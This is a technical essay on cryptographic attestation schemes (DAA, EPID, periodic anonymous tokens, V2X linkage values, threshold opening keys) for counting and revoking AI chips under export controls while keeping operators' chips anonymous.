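Ordinary DAA lets a device ask for a random basename, so one chip could answer under a hundred basenames and be counted as a hundred chips. To prevent this, the overseer or a treaty has to fix the basename, and the overseer has to reject statements made under any other.

But an overseer that could freely choose basenames could track chips. If it used "Site A" every month, each chip would keep its pseudonym, and the overseer could see how long each one stayed and when it disappeared. If it used one permanent basename at every site, it could also follow chips from one data centre to another.

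A basename that covers too few chips is just as revealing. If the overseer announces a separate basename for each server, each statement comes from one of eight chips, and if seven of them are switched off for repair, it can only come from the eighth. An overseer could covertly give one server its own basename by sending it "January " with an extra space and sending "January" to the rest of the site.

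In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) discuss the same danger for a related scheme that relies on shared time periods. Everyone must use the same text during a period and never use it again. They suggest that devices check whether their clocks have gone backwards since their last use. Making sure that all devices receive the same text is harder, and they accept that dishonest verifiers might exploit small differences between clocks.

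For AI chips, the overseer could publish each month's basename in a fixed format where every operator can see it, and the firmware could reject any basename in a different format or from an earlier month. Rejecting old basenames would also stop someone who seized the machines from getting past pseudonyms from each chip, as long as the firmware remained intact.

If future basenames are predictable, a reseller who has a GPU for an afternoon could make it generate its next sixty monthly pseudonyms and then recognise it in every count for five years. Adding to each basename a random number that is published only when the month begins would prevent this.

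The area a basename covers affects the accuracy of the count as well as privacy. A pseudonym doesn't show where a chip is, so a chip at Site A can also respond over the network for Site B. If each site has its own basename, the chip produces two unrelated pseudonyms and is counted twice. The US threshold applies across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One basename would therefore have to cover all of them. A basename shared by every operator would be safer still, because the overseer could also detect companies lending each other chips for the count. However, the overseer could then recognise a chip that moved between sites within the month.

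### Tokens that expose a cloned chip

Ten fake chips with the same stolen secret share its pseudonym, so they add nothing to the count. The overseer sees the repeated pseudonym but cannot tell whether someone copied the secret or an operator sent the same statement twice. It also never learns which chip the secret came from.

The 2006 scheme by Camenisch and colleagues reveals the identity of a cloned device but keeps honest devices anonymous. They designed it for cases such as road sensors that should report anonymously but not flood the system with false data. Each device can authenticate at most $n$ times per period, using $n$ single-use tokens that renew automatically when the next period begins.

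The device has a public key $Q$, which the issuer knows, and two secrets, the private key for $Q$ and a random seed. When it joins, the issuer signs both secrets without seeing them. To use token number $i$ in a given period, the device computes two random-looking elements, $S$ and $F$, from the seed, the period and $i$. $S$ is the token's serial number. The verifier sends a random number $r$, and the device answers with $S$ and a tag

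$$T = Q \cdot F^r.$$

It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it computed $S$ and $T$ correctly from secrets the issuer has signed, and that $i$ is within the limit.

A single tag says nothing about $Q$, because $F$ is unknown and masks it. But a device that authenticates more than $n$ times in a period has to reuse a serial number. The verifier will have sent a different random number $r'$ the second time, so it now has two tags, $T$ and $T'$, with the same $Q$ and $F$. Dividing one by the other cancels $Q$:

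$$T / T' = F^{\,r-r'}, \qquad F = (T/T')^{1/(r-r')}, \qquad Q = T / F^r.$$

This resembles finding a straight line from points on it. Any number of lines pass through one point, but two points determine the line and therefore where it crosses the axis.

A chip count would set $n$ to 1. A limit of 31 tokens a month would let a chip attest every day without anyone linking the days, but the overseer could not distinguish one chip that used 31 tokens from 31 chips that used one each. Under that limit, 310 tokens would show only that the operator had at least ten chips.

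The penalty for reuse could also affect an honest operator. If a GPU restarted during the count and lost its record of having answered, it would reveal its identity by answering again. Camenisch and colleagues offer an extension that tolerates a fixed number of accidental repeats. The verifier still detects each repeat and can leave it out of the count, but learns the device's identity only if the device exceeds that number.

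In other extensions, the verifier can prove to third parties that a particular device broke the limit, and nobody can fabricate such a proof against an honest device. This would matter if an overseer accused an operator and the host state wanted to check the accusation. The proof would show that one chip's credential had been used twice, whether by one party or two, but not who copied it. The issuer and verifiers can also trace the offender's other tokens, past and future. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2015) later worked on revoking the offender's credential more efficiently in *Periodic K-Times Anonymous Authentication With Efficient Revocation of Violator's Credential*.

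The 2006 scheme should be fast enough for a monthly count. With $n$ set to 1, using a token takes the device 13 multi-base exponentiations. An earlier scheme by Damgård and colleagues needed about 1,400 ordinary exponentiations to reduce a cheat's chance of success to one in a million. Unlike DAA, the 2006 scheme does not divide the work between a chip and its host, so a chipmaker would have to run all of it in the GPU's security processor or design a safe way to divide it. The chipmaker would also have to give each chip only one set of tokens, just as it would have to limit each chip to one DAA credential.

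### Linking signatures after the fact

Some group signatures need no basename. A designated party, the linker, holds a key that tests whether two signatures came from the same member, but the linker cannot identify that member. To everyone else, all signatures look unrelated. Chips would sign whenever the overseer asked, and the linker would later group a month's signatures by chip and report how many different chips had made them.

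Using a linker would suit the American rule in one respect, because an overseer may discover only in June that two data centres were already linked in January. If the January count used a separate basename for each site, the overseer can't go back and remove the duplicates from chips that answered at both, but a linker can still find them by comparing the old signatures. With a linker, the chips also don't need a clock or a defence against misleading basenames.

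In exchange, the operators have to rely entirely on the linker to link only the signatures it is told to. Its key works on every signature ever made, so a linker that exceeded its instructions, or a thief who stole the key, could link all of each chip's signatures into a complete history. One known signature, perhaps made in front of an inspector, would then identify the chip throughout that history. Monthly basenames avoid this risk because there is no such key. The overseer also has to trust the linker's total unless the linker can prove it, whereas with DAA anyone who has the signatures and the list of revoked secrets can repeat the count.

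### Chips that do not answer

As long as the chips' secrets stay secret and the issuer gives credentials only to real chips, an operator cannot make its fleet look bigger than the number of chips it can get to answer. Each secret it extracts adds at most one chip to the count. But nothing forces a chip to answer. The operator can leave out a rack and the remaining signatures will still be valid, so the count is only a lower bound on the number of chips.

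Under a limit like the American one, the operator wants its total to look small, but the count only prevents it from looking too large. A result above 12,000,000 TPP shows that the operator has access to chips with that much performance, while a result below it shows very little. Even the high result would not establish that the threshold applies, because the rule concerns computing supplied to certain customers and a GPU's attestation does not show who is renting it.

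The count could be checked against an independent figure for how many chips the operator should have. If delivery records show 1,000 H100s at a site and 1,000 different pseudonyms arrive, every delivered chip is accounted for, unless the operator has borrowed or bought others to replace missing ones. If only 940 arrive, the operator has to explain the other 60 chips, which may be broken, switched off or gone. In this comparison the operator wants to appear to have all its chips, so it helps that the count is hard to inflate.

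The November rule may generate some of the necessary records. It requires licences for exports to five countries that the US considers prone to diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies if they submit reports. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An overseer could use the reports if they gave quantities by model and site, and if the overseer also recorded resales, repairs and scrapped chips. The chipmaker's sales records could supply some of the missing information, but neither source would include second-hand or smuggled chips.

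With a reliable total of its chips, an operator could show that it was below the threshold by counting those that do not serve the restricted customers. An operator with 1,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, may use up to 759 of them for those customers, so it needs to show that at least 241 are working for someone else. Leaving chips out of this count would only hurt its case. The overseer would still need customer records or software on the server as evidence of who was using the 241.

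## Revoking a chip that cannot be named

A count of anonymous chips is wrong if it includes statements made with a stolen key or by a chip smuggled abroad. An issuer ordinarily revokes a device by publishing its certificate's serial number, but an anonymous signature contains no serial number. Plain DAA lets every verifier reject a chip only after its secret has become public, so a thief who keeps the secret private can go on using it.

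Intel designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to fill this gap and used it for attestation in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that isolates a program and its data in a protected area of memory called an enclave. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) states that billions of chips contain EPID.

### The revocation lists

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) keeps DAA's credential and pseudonym and adds new ways to exclude a member. A revocation manager, who may also be the issuer, publishes the revocation lists.

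The private-key list contains secrets that have leaked, and verifiers check signatures against it as they do in DAA. Once a secret is listed, anyone who stored the chip's old signatures can use the same check to link them to one another. Brickell and Li describe this as a deliberate penalty in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*. But if a thief extracted the secret from a data centre's GPU, the penalty would fall on the data centre.

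The signature list is used to revoke a stolen secret that only the thief knows. In Brickell and Li's example, a server gives film decryption keys to devices that authenticate with EPID. An attacker uses a stolen EPID secret to get a decryption key and builds that key into a program that copies films. When investigators find the program, they can look up which anonymous signature the attacker used to get the key. They don't know the signer's secret or identity, but they can put the signature on the list, and verifiers will then refuse whoever made it.

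When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a pseudonym computed under the issuer's basename. The issuer can later add that pseudonym to the issuer list, without needing a leaked secret or a suspicious signature.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, written for software developers, also describes how the issuer can revoke a whole group at once and how a verifier can keep a private blacklist of pseudonyms. The blacklist requires no extra proof from the chip, but it works only as long as the verifier keeps using the same basename. If a count used a new basename each month, the blacklist would be useless after a month.

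### How a chip proves that a signature was not its own

Each entry on the signature list consists of an element $J_i$ and a pseudonym $K_i$ copied from an old signature. A chip with the secret $f$ has to prove that it did not make that signature by proving that $J_i^f \neq K_i$.

The chip could simply reveal $J_i^f$. But it would then reveal the same value every time it signed with that entry on the list, and anyone could link its signatures. Brickell and Li therefore have the chip pick a fresh random number $x$ and send

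$$U = J_i^x, \qquad V = K_i^x, \qquad W = U^f.$$

If this chip made the listed signature, then $K_i = J_i^f$, so $V$ and $W$ both equal $J_i^{xf}$ and the verifier rejects the chip. If another chip made the signature, $V$ and $W$ differ. The chip also proves that it used the same $x$ in $U$ and $V$, and that the $f$ in $W$ is the one in its current pseudonym, so it can't pass the test with a different secret.

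In the toy group used earlier, suppose the manager lists the February pseudonym 12, whose $J_i$ is 3. The chip with $f = 7$ picks $x = 2$ and sends $U = 9$, $V = 6$ and $W = 4$. It passes because $V$ and $W$ differ. Next time it picks $x = 5$ and sends $U = 13$, $V = 18$ and $W = 9$. In a group of realistic size, nobody could link the two sets of numbers. The chip that made the listed signature has $f = 4$. With $x = 2$ it would have to send $W = 9^4$, which is 6 in this group and equal to $V$, so it would fail.

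The repaired TPM design makes this slightly harder. The chip does not work on elements that the host supplies, so each entry has to include the text from which the chip can calculate $J_i$ itself. Camenisch and colleagues rejected one earlier repair partly because it ruled out signature lists.

An overseer could also use the list to identify which chip made an old statement. It would add the statement's signature to the list and ask every machine at a site to sign again. The chip that failed would be the one that made the statement. Brickell and Li accept that someone can trace a listed device, but they argue that the user can find out, because the device has to receive the list before it can sign. Their slides on identity cards, *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, propose using the list as a government watch list. Each card would respond only to lists signed by an authority, and its settings would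 determine how soon it notified its holder.

### How cost grows with the list

In the 2010 version of EPID, the verifier does one exponentiation for each entry on the private-key list, and the chip does no extra work. For each entry on the signature list, the chip does three exponentiations and the verifier does two. If the chip combines its proofs, it does two and the verifier does one. The slides give a signing time of less than 20 milliseconds with an empty list, plus less than 10 milliseconds for each revoked signature, but don't specify the processor. The chip can do almost all of this work before it has the message to sign.

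Protection against quantum computers makes the signatures much larger. Jeudy and Sanders put the signatures of an earlier lattice-based scheme at 854 megabytes for a revocation list of 1,000 entries, and say that a hash-based scheme from 2024 takes close to 90 seconds to sign with a list of that length. The sizes they give for their own scheme are estimates, as they have not yet implemented it.

| Entries on the signature list | Extra signing time at 10 milliseconds per entry | Signature size in Jeudy and Sanders' quantum-resistant scheme |
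|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 172 kilobytes |
| 100 | 1 second | 649 kilobytes |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 5.4 megabytes |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 53 megabytes |

A GPU that attests once a month could spare 100 seconds. If its security processor were ten times slower, it would need about 17 minutes. To check 1,000 chips against 1,000 entries, the overseer would have to verify a million proofs, which would take one processor just under three hours at 10 milliseconds each. A million chips would take nearly four months of processor time, though the overseer could divide the work among many machines.

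The list can also grow faster than the number of bad chips. According to Intel's documentation, several entries may come from the same device, since nobody can link them. The issuer can remove such entries once it learns the secret used to produce them.

### Foreshadow

In August 2018, academic researchers disclosed Foreshadow, an attack they had used to extract attestation keys from SGX processors. With such a key, an attacker could sign reports about enclaves that did not exist, and a verifier would believe the reports came from a genuine Intel processor.

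EPID's lists could not deal with thefts that nobody had noticed. If a thief never published the key, Intel had nothing to put on the private-key list. The signature list worked only if somebody knew that a particular report was false. Verifiers could not tell which machine had signed which report, so one leaked key cast doubt on every report from its group. They could not reject the suspect machine's reports and continue to trust the others.

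The remaining option was to renew the keys of whole groups. Intel issued updates that fixed the vulnerability, and updated processors obtained new attestation keys, so verifiers could distinguish them from processors that might still be vulnerable. Intel calls this kind of renewal TCB Recovery, after the trusted computing base, the components on which a system's security depends.

Group-wide renewal is slow because it affects every honest owner. Intel postponed enforcing one set of 2022 updates through EPID attestation because of feedback from partners and functional problems in some products. It then aimed to start by 18 April 2023. Earlier enforcement would have caused honest machines without the updates to fail attestation, but the delay left verifiers unable to require the updates through attestation. Renewal also did not end the thefts. In 2020, researchers again extracted EPID keys,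 this time from machines with the latest updates.

### Intel's return to certificates

Intel's replacement gives each platform its own certificate and uses ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature scheme. Intel supplies certificates, revocation lists and update information that customers can use to build their own verification services. If a thousand supposedly different machines present the same certificate, a verifier can see that something is wrong, and Intel can revoke that certificate without affecting other processors. Intel gave up the signer's anonymity to make revocation this precise. The new keys are not necessarily harder to steal, since researchers extracted some of them in 2025 too.

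Intel says it removed EPID from its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and all later ones primarily because data-centre customers preferred ECDSA, which relied less on Intel's infrastructure. According to Intel, a verifier using EPID had to fetch the group's signature list from Intel's service and send it to the machine, whose report then went back to Intel. Even a valid machine failed if it received the wrong list. Intel ended the EPID service on 2 April 2025, saying that many of the products that used it were past their servicing lifetime and that newer ones supported only ECDSA.

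Neither explanation mentions the stolen keys. The customers' preference also does not show that operators would reject anonymity towards an overseer, because a data centre that checks its own processors has no reason to hide their identities from itself.

### Compromised chips and diverted chips

A compromised chip is one whose secret someone has extracted. A diverted chip's secret is still safe, but the chip is somewhere, or with someone, that its export terms forbid. EPID's designers allowed for revoking identity cards that were lost or suspended, but for hardware authentication they meant to revoke only compromised devices. Brickell and Li write that if a platform is stolen or changes owner, "there is no need to revoke the EPID key inside", because the platform is still valid. An overseer enforcing export controls would need to revoke the key because the chip had been stolen or had changed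 owner.

For a compromised AI chip, EPID's lists work as Intel intended. If the chip's secret becomes public, the overseer can add it to the private-key list, check old signatures against it, and correct earlier counts. The signature list works only for new signatures, because each signature contains proofs about the list as it stood when the signature was made.

Nobody knows a diverted chip's secret, but the overseer could still revoke the chip through the signature list if it had a signature it knew the chip had made. An operator's servers can record which GPU signed which statement, so an honest operator that lost 60 GPUs to thieves could hand over an old signature from each. But an operator that had secretly sold the 60 GPUs could hand over signatures from 60 broken ones instead. To prevent this, the overseer could collect a signature and serial number from every chip on delivery.

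The issuer's records would make even that unnecessary. In the pairing-based scheme described earlier, NVIDIA would receive $B$ and $D = B^f$ when a chip joined, and would know which chip sent them. The signature list contains pairs of this kind. Jeudy and Sanders also note that a group manager could collect what it needs for revocation when members register. If someone reported a chip missing by its serial number, NVIDIA could list the matching pair. But it could also list the pair for any other chip, and locate that chip by seeing which machine failed to attest.

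All of this assumes somebody has already discovered the diversion, perhaps through an inspection or a location check. A revoked GPU also still computes, so its new owner loses only the ability to attest, which they may never have needed. Revocation would at least stop the GPU from answering later counts over the network as if it were still at its old site.

### Expiry, accumulators and small groups

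NVIDIA could let every credential expire after a month instead of keeping a list of bad chips. To renew, a GPU would identify itself to NVIDIA as it did when it joined, and NVIDIA would refuse to renew the credential if someone had reported the GPU missing. A million GPUs would require one renewal about every 2.6 seconds, a light load for a server. Signing time would not increase with the number of revoked chips, but a diverted chip could continue to attest for up to a month after the report. All credentials would need the same expiry date, since different dates would divide the chips into smaller anonymity sets.

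Monthly renewal brings back part of the Privacy CA's problem. NVIDIA would have to keep a sensitive service running, and would learn every month which GPUs were active and from which network addresses. It could also stop a whole country's GPUs from attesting by refusing to renew their credentials, a power a host state might not accept. In existing group signature schemes, a key generally becomes permanently useless once it expires, so Sanders's *Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature* looks for more flexible control of when members may sign.

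An accumulator compresses a whole set into one short value. Suppose the issuer assigns the primes 3, 5 and 7 to three chips and publishes $g^{3 \times 5 \times 7} = g^{105}$. The chip with prime 5 gets a "witness", $g^{3 \times 7} = g^{21}$. Raising the witness to the power 5 gives $g^{105}$, which confirms that the chip is in the set. In practice the chip proves this in zero knowledge, without revealing its prime or its witness.

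To revoke chip 7, the issuer publishes a new value, $g^{15}$. Chip 5 can update its witness from public information:

$$\frac{(g^{15})^3}{(g^{21})^2} = g^{45-42} = g^3, \qquad (g^3)^5 = g^{15}.$$

Chip 7 would need the seventh root of $g^{15}$. In a suitable group, nobody knows a practical way to find it without the issuer's secret.

Checking membership takes the same time no matter how many chips the issuer has revoked, but Brickell and Li point out that every member has to update after each join or revocation. *Accumulators and U-Prove Revocation* (2013) instead lets a holder of Microsoft's U-Prove credential prove that it is not on a blacklist, so new members don't have to trigger updates.

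Accumulators suit diverted chips better than secretly compromised ones. NVIDIA could remove a missing chip's prime if it had recorded which prime it gave to each serial number. A verifier that catches a forged anonymous statement doesn't know which prime to remove, and Jeudy and Sanders note that some authority would first have to identify the signer. The updates can also reveal information. *CRSet* (2025) criticises AnonCreds, an anonymous credential system that uses an accumulator, for publishing which credentials the issuer has revoked. If NVIDIA numbered credentials in order of sale, outsiders might guess whose shipment had gone missing.

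Smaller groups keep the signature list short. In Brickell and Li's example, a group of 10,000 members with at most 2% revoked has no more than 200 entries on its list, which would add at most two seconds to each signature. When the list gets too long, the issuer can start a new group and let members join once they prove they are not on the old list.

But the verifier sees which group a signature comes from. Suppose NVIDIA divided a million GPUs at random into 100 groups of 10,000. A site with 1,000 GPUs would have about ten from each group, so the verifier could narrow the signer of each statement down to about ten chips. If NVIDIA filled the groups in order of production, a whole group might belong to one company.

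| Method | Delay after someone reports a diverted chip | Cost | Loss of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature list | Until verifiers use the new list | Grows with each entry | A listed chip can be found by seeing which machine fails |
| Monthly credentials | Up to a month | One renewal per chip per month | The issuer sees which chips renew and from where |
| Accumulator | Until verifiers require the new value | Constant per signature, plus updates to witnesses | Updates may show which credentials the issuer revoked |
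| Small groups with signature lists | Until verifiers use the group's new list | Shorter lists, but more groups to manage | Every signature reveals the signer's group |

For a monthly chip count, credentials that expire each month would probably be the simplest way to exclude diverted chips, since a faster method would rarely change the next count. The overseer would still need the private-key list to revoke credentials whose secrets became public. A thief who had both a chip's credential secret and its identity key could keep renewing the credential until someone noticed two renewal requests for the same GPU in one month.

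## Identifying a chip only when several authorities agree

An overseer can revoke a misbehaving chip without learning which one it is, but an investigator will often want its serial number to trace the buyer through the chipmaker's sales records. DAA has no opening key, so it cannot reveal the serial number. A classic group signature scheme has an opening key, and whoever holds it can identify any chip at any time. Some designs divide this power, so that several authorities must cooperate to link signatures or identify the chips that made them.

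*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, which a group of carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation for road safety. V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", refers to radio messages between cars and whatever is around them.

### Pseudonym certificates for cars

A connected car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second, so nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. It signs each message so receivers can ignore fakes. If it always used the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) therefore gives each car at least 20 certificates a week, none of which contains its identity, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. A car can store up to three years' supply, or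 3,120 certificates.

Several organisations share the work, and no single one has enough information to track a car:

- The registration authority knows which car requested certificates but cannot read the certificates it passes on.
- The certificate issuer sees the certificates but not which car they are for, because the registration authority shuffles requests from many cars before forwarding them.
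- Two linkage authorities each supply half of a number that goes into every certificate.
- The misbehaviour authority investigates complaints from other cars.

The complaints are necessary because a message with a valid signature can still be false. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a car with tampered sensors can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check.

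### Linkage values and hash chains

For each car, the first linkage authority picks a random seed $s_1(0)$. Every week it hashes the previous week's seed together with its own identifier, $a_1$:

$$s_1(i) = h(a_1, s_1(i-1)).$$

From the seed for week $i$, it calculates a different value for each certificate $j$:

$$p_1(i,j) = F(s_1(i), a_1, j).$$

$F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. The second linkage authority does the same with a seed of its own, and both encrypt their values so that only the certificate issuer can read them. The issuer combines the two into the linkage value, which it writes into the certificate:

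$$v(i,j) = p_1(i,j) \oplus p_2(i,j).$$

The operation $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, if the two values are 1011 and 0110, the linkage value is 1101, though real linkage values have 72 bits. An authority that knows only 1011 cannot recognise the certificate, because the other value could be anything.

Suppose the misbehaviour authority receives complaints about two certificates and suspects they belong to the same car. It gets the encrypted halves from the issuer and asks one linkage authority whether they match. The linkage authority can answer with just yes or no.

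If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, the registration authority stops giving it new certificates. The linkage authorities hand over their seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds on the revocation list. Every receiver can then calculate the car's linkage values for this week and all later weeks, and ignore its messages. A list of 10,000 revoked cars is about 400 kilobytes, or roughly 40 bytes per car, and each entry can cancel thousands of certificates.

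Past trips stay private because the hash works in only one direction. Anyone with this week's seed can calculate next week's but has no practical way to calculate last week's, so they still can't link broadcasts they recorded from the car a month ago.

This protection does not extend to trips the car made earlier in the week of its revocation, because the published seeds cover that whole week. Trips from earlier weeks stay hidden from the public, but the two linkage authorities keep the original seeds and could reconstruct the car's full history if they colluded.

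Brecht and colleagues therefore require different organisations to run the two linkage authorities. They also separate the issuer from the registration authority and from both linkage authorities, and keep the misbehaviour authority separate from all of these. The system protects against one dishonest insider, but two in the right positions could track cars.

The misbehaviour authority never learns which car it has revoked, because the registration authority blocks the car without revealing its long-term certificate. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) discusses an alternative in which several trusted parties jointly trace a pseudonym to a vehicle's identity and then revoke the vehicle. The paper criticises this approach because a revoked vehicle loses its privacy.

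AI chips could use linkage values too. They would need only ordinary signatures, which NVIDIA's GPUs already produce, so linkage values might be easier to add to existing chips than DAA. For a monthly count, each chip would have to receive only one certificate a month.

### Few cars on the road

The SCMS has had little use so far. In January 2017 the US government proposed requiring the technology in new cars, but the plan died that year, according to Kenney (2026), in *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication*. Kenney, a researcher at Toyota, counts thousands of roadside units in the United States but very few equipped vehicles. Europe, which has its own credential system, has more than 2.5 million equipped vehicles.

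Several companies sell SCMS certificates commercially, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024). The rules for keeping the authorities separate are less developed. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from the industry association 5GAA, found no commonly accepted certificate policy in the United States or Canada. 5GAA's draft policy lets one participant take on several roles unless a rule explicitly prohibits it. North American providers are also expected to write their own revocation procedures, according to ISO/TC 204's *Regional Considerations in ITS Cybersecurity*. The separation between the authorities therefore depends on rules that each provider may interpret differently, and there is little experience to show whether a linkage authority would refuse an improper request.

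### An encrypted identity in every signature

To find out a chip's serial number, the authorities need a signature that they can open. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which the holder of the opening key (the opener) must also prove that it named the right member, so it can't blame an innocent one.

A common way to build such a scheme is to put the signer's identity into each signature in encrypted form. The opener has a secret number $z$ and publishes $Z = P^z$, where $P$ is a fixed public element as before. A chip whose identity is the group element $M$ picks a fresh random number $r$ and includes two elements in its signature:

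$$R = P^r, \qquad N = M \cdot Z^r.$$

The chip adds a zero-knowledge proof that $M$ is the identity in its credential, which prevents the chip from encrypting nonsense or another chip's identity. The opener computes $R^z$, which equals $Z^r$, and divides $N$ by this value to get $M$.

To split the opening key among five holders so that any three can use it, the holders need a curve that passes through $z$:

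$$z(t) = z + at + bt^2.$$

Holder number $t$ gets the value $z(t)$ as its share. Three points on such a curve determine the curve and therefore $z$, its value at zero. Two points reveal nothing about $z$, because for every possible $z$ there is such a curve that passes through both points and has the value $z$ at zero.

The holders don't have to put their shares together to open a signature. Each raises $R$ to the power of its share and sends only the result. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the results combine as follows:

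$$R^z = \left(R^{z(1)}\right)^3 \cdot \left(R^{z(2)}\right)^{-3} \cdot R^{z(3)}.$$

This works because $3z(1) - 3z(2) + z(3) = z$ for any curve of this form. Other trios use different exponents.

This example uses the toy group from the earlier sections, the 11 powers of 2 modulo 23. The secret is $z = 4$ and the curve is $4 + t + t^2$. The five shares, which are the curve's values at $t = 1$ to $5$ modulo 11, are 6, 10, 5, 2 and 1. A chip with the identity 9 picks $r = 3$ and sends $R = 8$ and $N = 18$. The first three holders calculate $8^6$, $8^{10}$ and $8^5$ modulo 23 and get 13, 3 and 16. Combining these with the formula gives 2, and dividing 18 by 2 gives the chip's identity, 9.

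*Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures*, by Towa, Drijvers and colleagues, gives formal definitions and security proofs for schemes with this kind of shared opening. Each signature contains only two group elements and three numbers. The paper also divides the issuer's role among several parties, so that no single party can admit members. That would stop a chipmaker from secretly enrolling fake chips on its own, though the other issuers would still depend on the chipmaker to tell them which chips were genuine.

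### Five holders for an AI chip

Suppose the five holders are the chipmaker, the exporting state, the host state, a neutral body and an association of data-centre operators. An overseer receives an anonymous statement that should have come from Site A, but other evidence places the sender in a country where the chip is not allowed. The exporting state asks to open the signature. If the chipmaker and the host state agree, the three can recover the chip's serial number without the other two.

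Any three holders can open a signature or stop the others from opening one, but fewer than three can do neither. Four of the ten possible trios leave out the host state. The most worrying of these for the host state is the chipmaker, the exporting state and the operators' association. NVIDIA is an American company, so the US government might be able to compel it to use its share. If the association were also based in the United States, the US government might control three shares and could identify any chip without the agreement of anyone abroad.

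A host state could gain a second share in a similar way if it controlled the operators in its territory and they dominated the association. With two shares, it would need only one ally to block every request.

The designers could instead require both states and any one of the other three holders to use the key, which would let either state block its use. To arrange this, they would write $z$ as the sum of three numbers, give one to each state, and give a copy of the third to each of the other holders.

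| Rule | Smallest groups that can open | Who can block | If the exporting state controls the chipmaker and the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 10 trios | Any three holders | It can open signatures alone |
| Any four of five | 5 groups of four | Any two holders | It needs one more holder |
| Both states and one other | 3 trios | Either state, or the other three together | It needs the host state |

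The last rule protects the host state most but is also the most likely to cause deadlock. A government that tolerates smuggling could refuse every request, and rival governments might refuse each other's requests on principle. After a refusal, the overseer could still use a signature list to exclude the chip. The states could also agree in advance that an unexplained refusal counts against the operator's compliance.

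The vehicle system already requires several parties to agree, though for another purpose. Under 5GAA's draft, three of five "electors" must sign the list of trusted root certificates. Everyone can see that list, so an improper decision is visible, but holders of an opening key could do their calculations in private.

### Conditions, time limits and logs

The parties could agree in writing when the holders may open a signature. For example, they might allow it when two statements suggest that someone has copied a chip's secret, but not when a government just wants to know which chips a company uses. The conditions should also specify what counts as evidence, since a false statement can have a valid signature.

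Opening traces a suspicious statement to a chip. If an operator reports a particular chip missing, revocation is better, because the holders would have to open every statement to find the ones that chip made, which would destroy the anonymity of every other chip. If a thief has copied a chip's secret, opening the thief's statements identifies the chip the secret came from, not the thief.

The holders can open one signature without gaining the ability to open others. Each signature has its own random $r$, so the results that the holders calculate for one signature are useless for another. But if three holders pool their shares instead of these results, they recover $z$ and can open every signature made under that key.

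A new opening key each month would reduce the damage. The overseer could publish it with the month's basename, and the holders could delete their old shares after a year. If at least three of the five holders had deleted every copy of their old shares, a government that later seized the remaining ones could not identify the signers of older statements. However, no holder can prove to the others that it kept no copy.

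For the SCMS, Brecht and colleagues recommend that the misbehaviour authority sign each request, that the other authorities limit how many they answer, and that auditors regularly inspect the records. Holders of an opening key could also publish an entry for each opening, perhaps after a delay to protect an investigation. The entry could list the date, the grounds and the holders who took part, but not the chip's identity.

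Three holders could decrypt an identity on their own computers without recording it in the log, and a government could order a holder to cooperate and keep the order secret. Storing each share in a tamper-resistant device that works only after the request appears in the log would make secret decryption harder, but everyone would then have to trust the device's maker.

*Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (2019) describes another approach, *accountable tracing*, in which the group manager decides, when each member joins, whether that member's signatures can be opened. The manager can later reveal which members it made traceable. A chipmaker acting as group manager could make only chips sold to high-risk destinations traceable, and operators could eventually check that it had done so. The check would not show which traceable chips' signatures the chipmaker had actually opened.

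### The Clipper chip

Any key that lets governments undo someone's privacy invites comparison with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip was designed to encrypt communications while letting law-enforcement agencies obtain the key to decrypt them. Two federal agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key. Security experts and privacy advocates objected that criminals might exploit this mechanism, and the government abandoned the chip.

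AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that critics of the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on AI chips, have compared these checks to Clipper. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied that measuring signal delays would reveal neither the chip's exact location nor anything about a customer's work.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, lists three differences between Clipper and the bill's location checks. Clipper needed new hardware, while location checks could come in a software update. Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, but location software would have no access to a chip's data. Clipper was also a classified programme with secret algorithms, whereas under the bill companies would run the checks and notify the government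 only of problems.

The second difference is the most important, and it is convincing for a plain location check, which involves no decryption key. A scheme with an opening key does have one, but it decrypts a chip's identity, not a customer's data, so even a complete leak would not expose anyone's model or messages. The comparison with Clipper therefore remains weak in this respect.

But the objection to keeping such a key at all still applies. An opening key is a lasting secret that removes everyone's anonymity if the wrong people get it, including for statements they collected earlier. Operators have to trust its holders to resist theft and political pressure, and may never find out if that trust was misplaced. The third difference also weakens, because a scheme with public algorithms can still allow secret openings.

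Clipper also shows that splitting a key does not by itself make control independent, because both halves would have belonged to agencies of the same government. A three-of-five scheme for AI chips would have the same defect if one government could command three of the holders.

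## Certifying a property instead of a configuration

DAA and its successors hide which chip signed a statement, but the statement can still list the chip's exact firmware and settings. Property-based attestation hides those too, because the chip proves only that it has a stated property, such as running approved firmware. Researchers developed the idea for personal computers with TPMs, beginning with two papers in 2004.

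### The case against exact hashes

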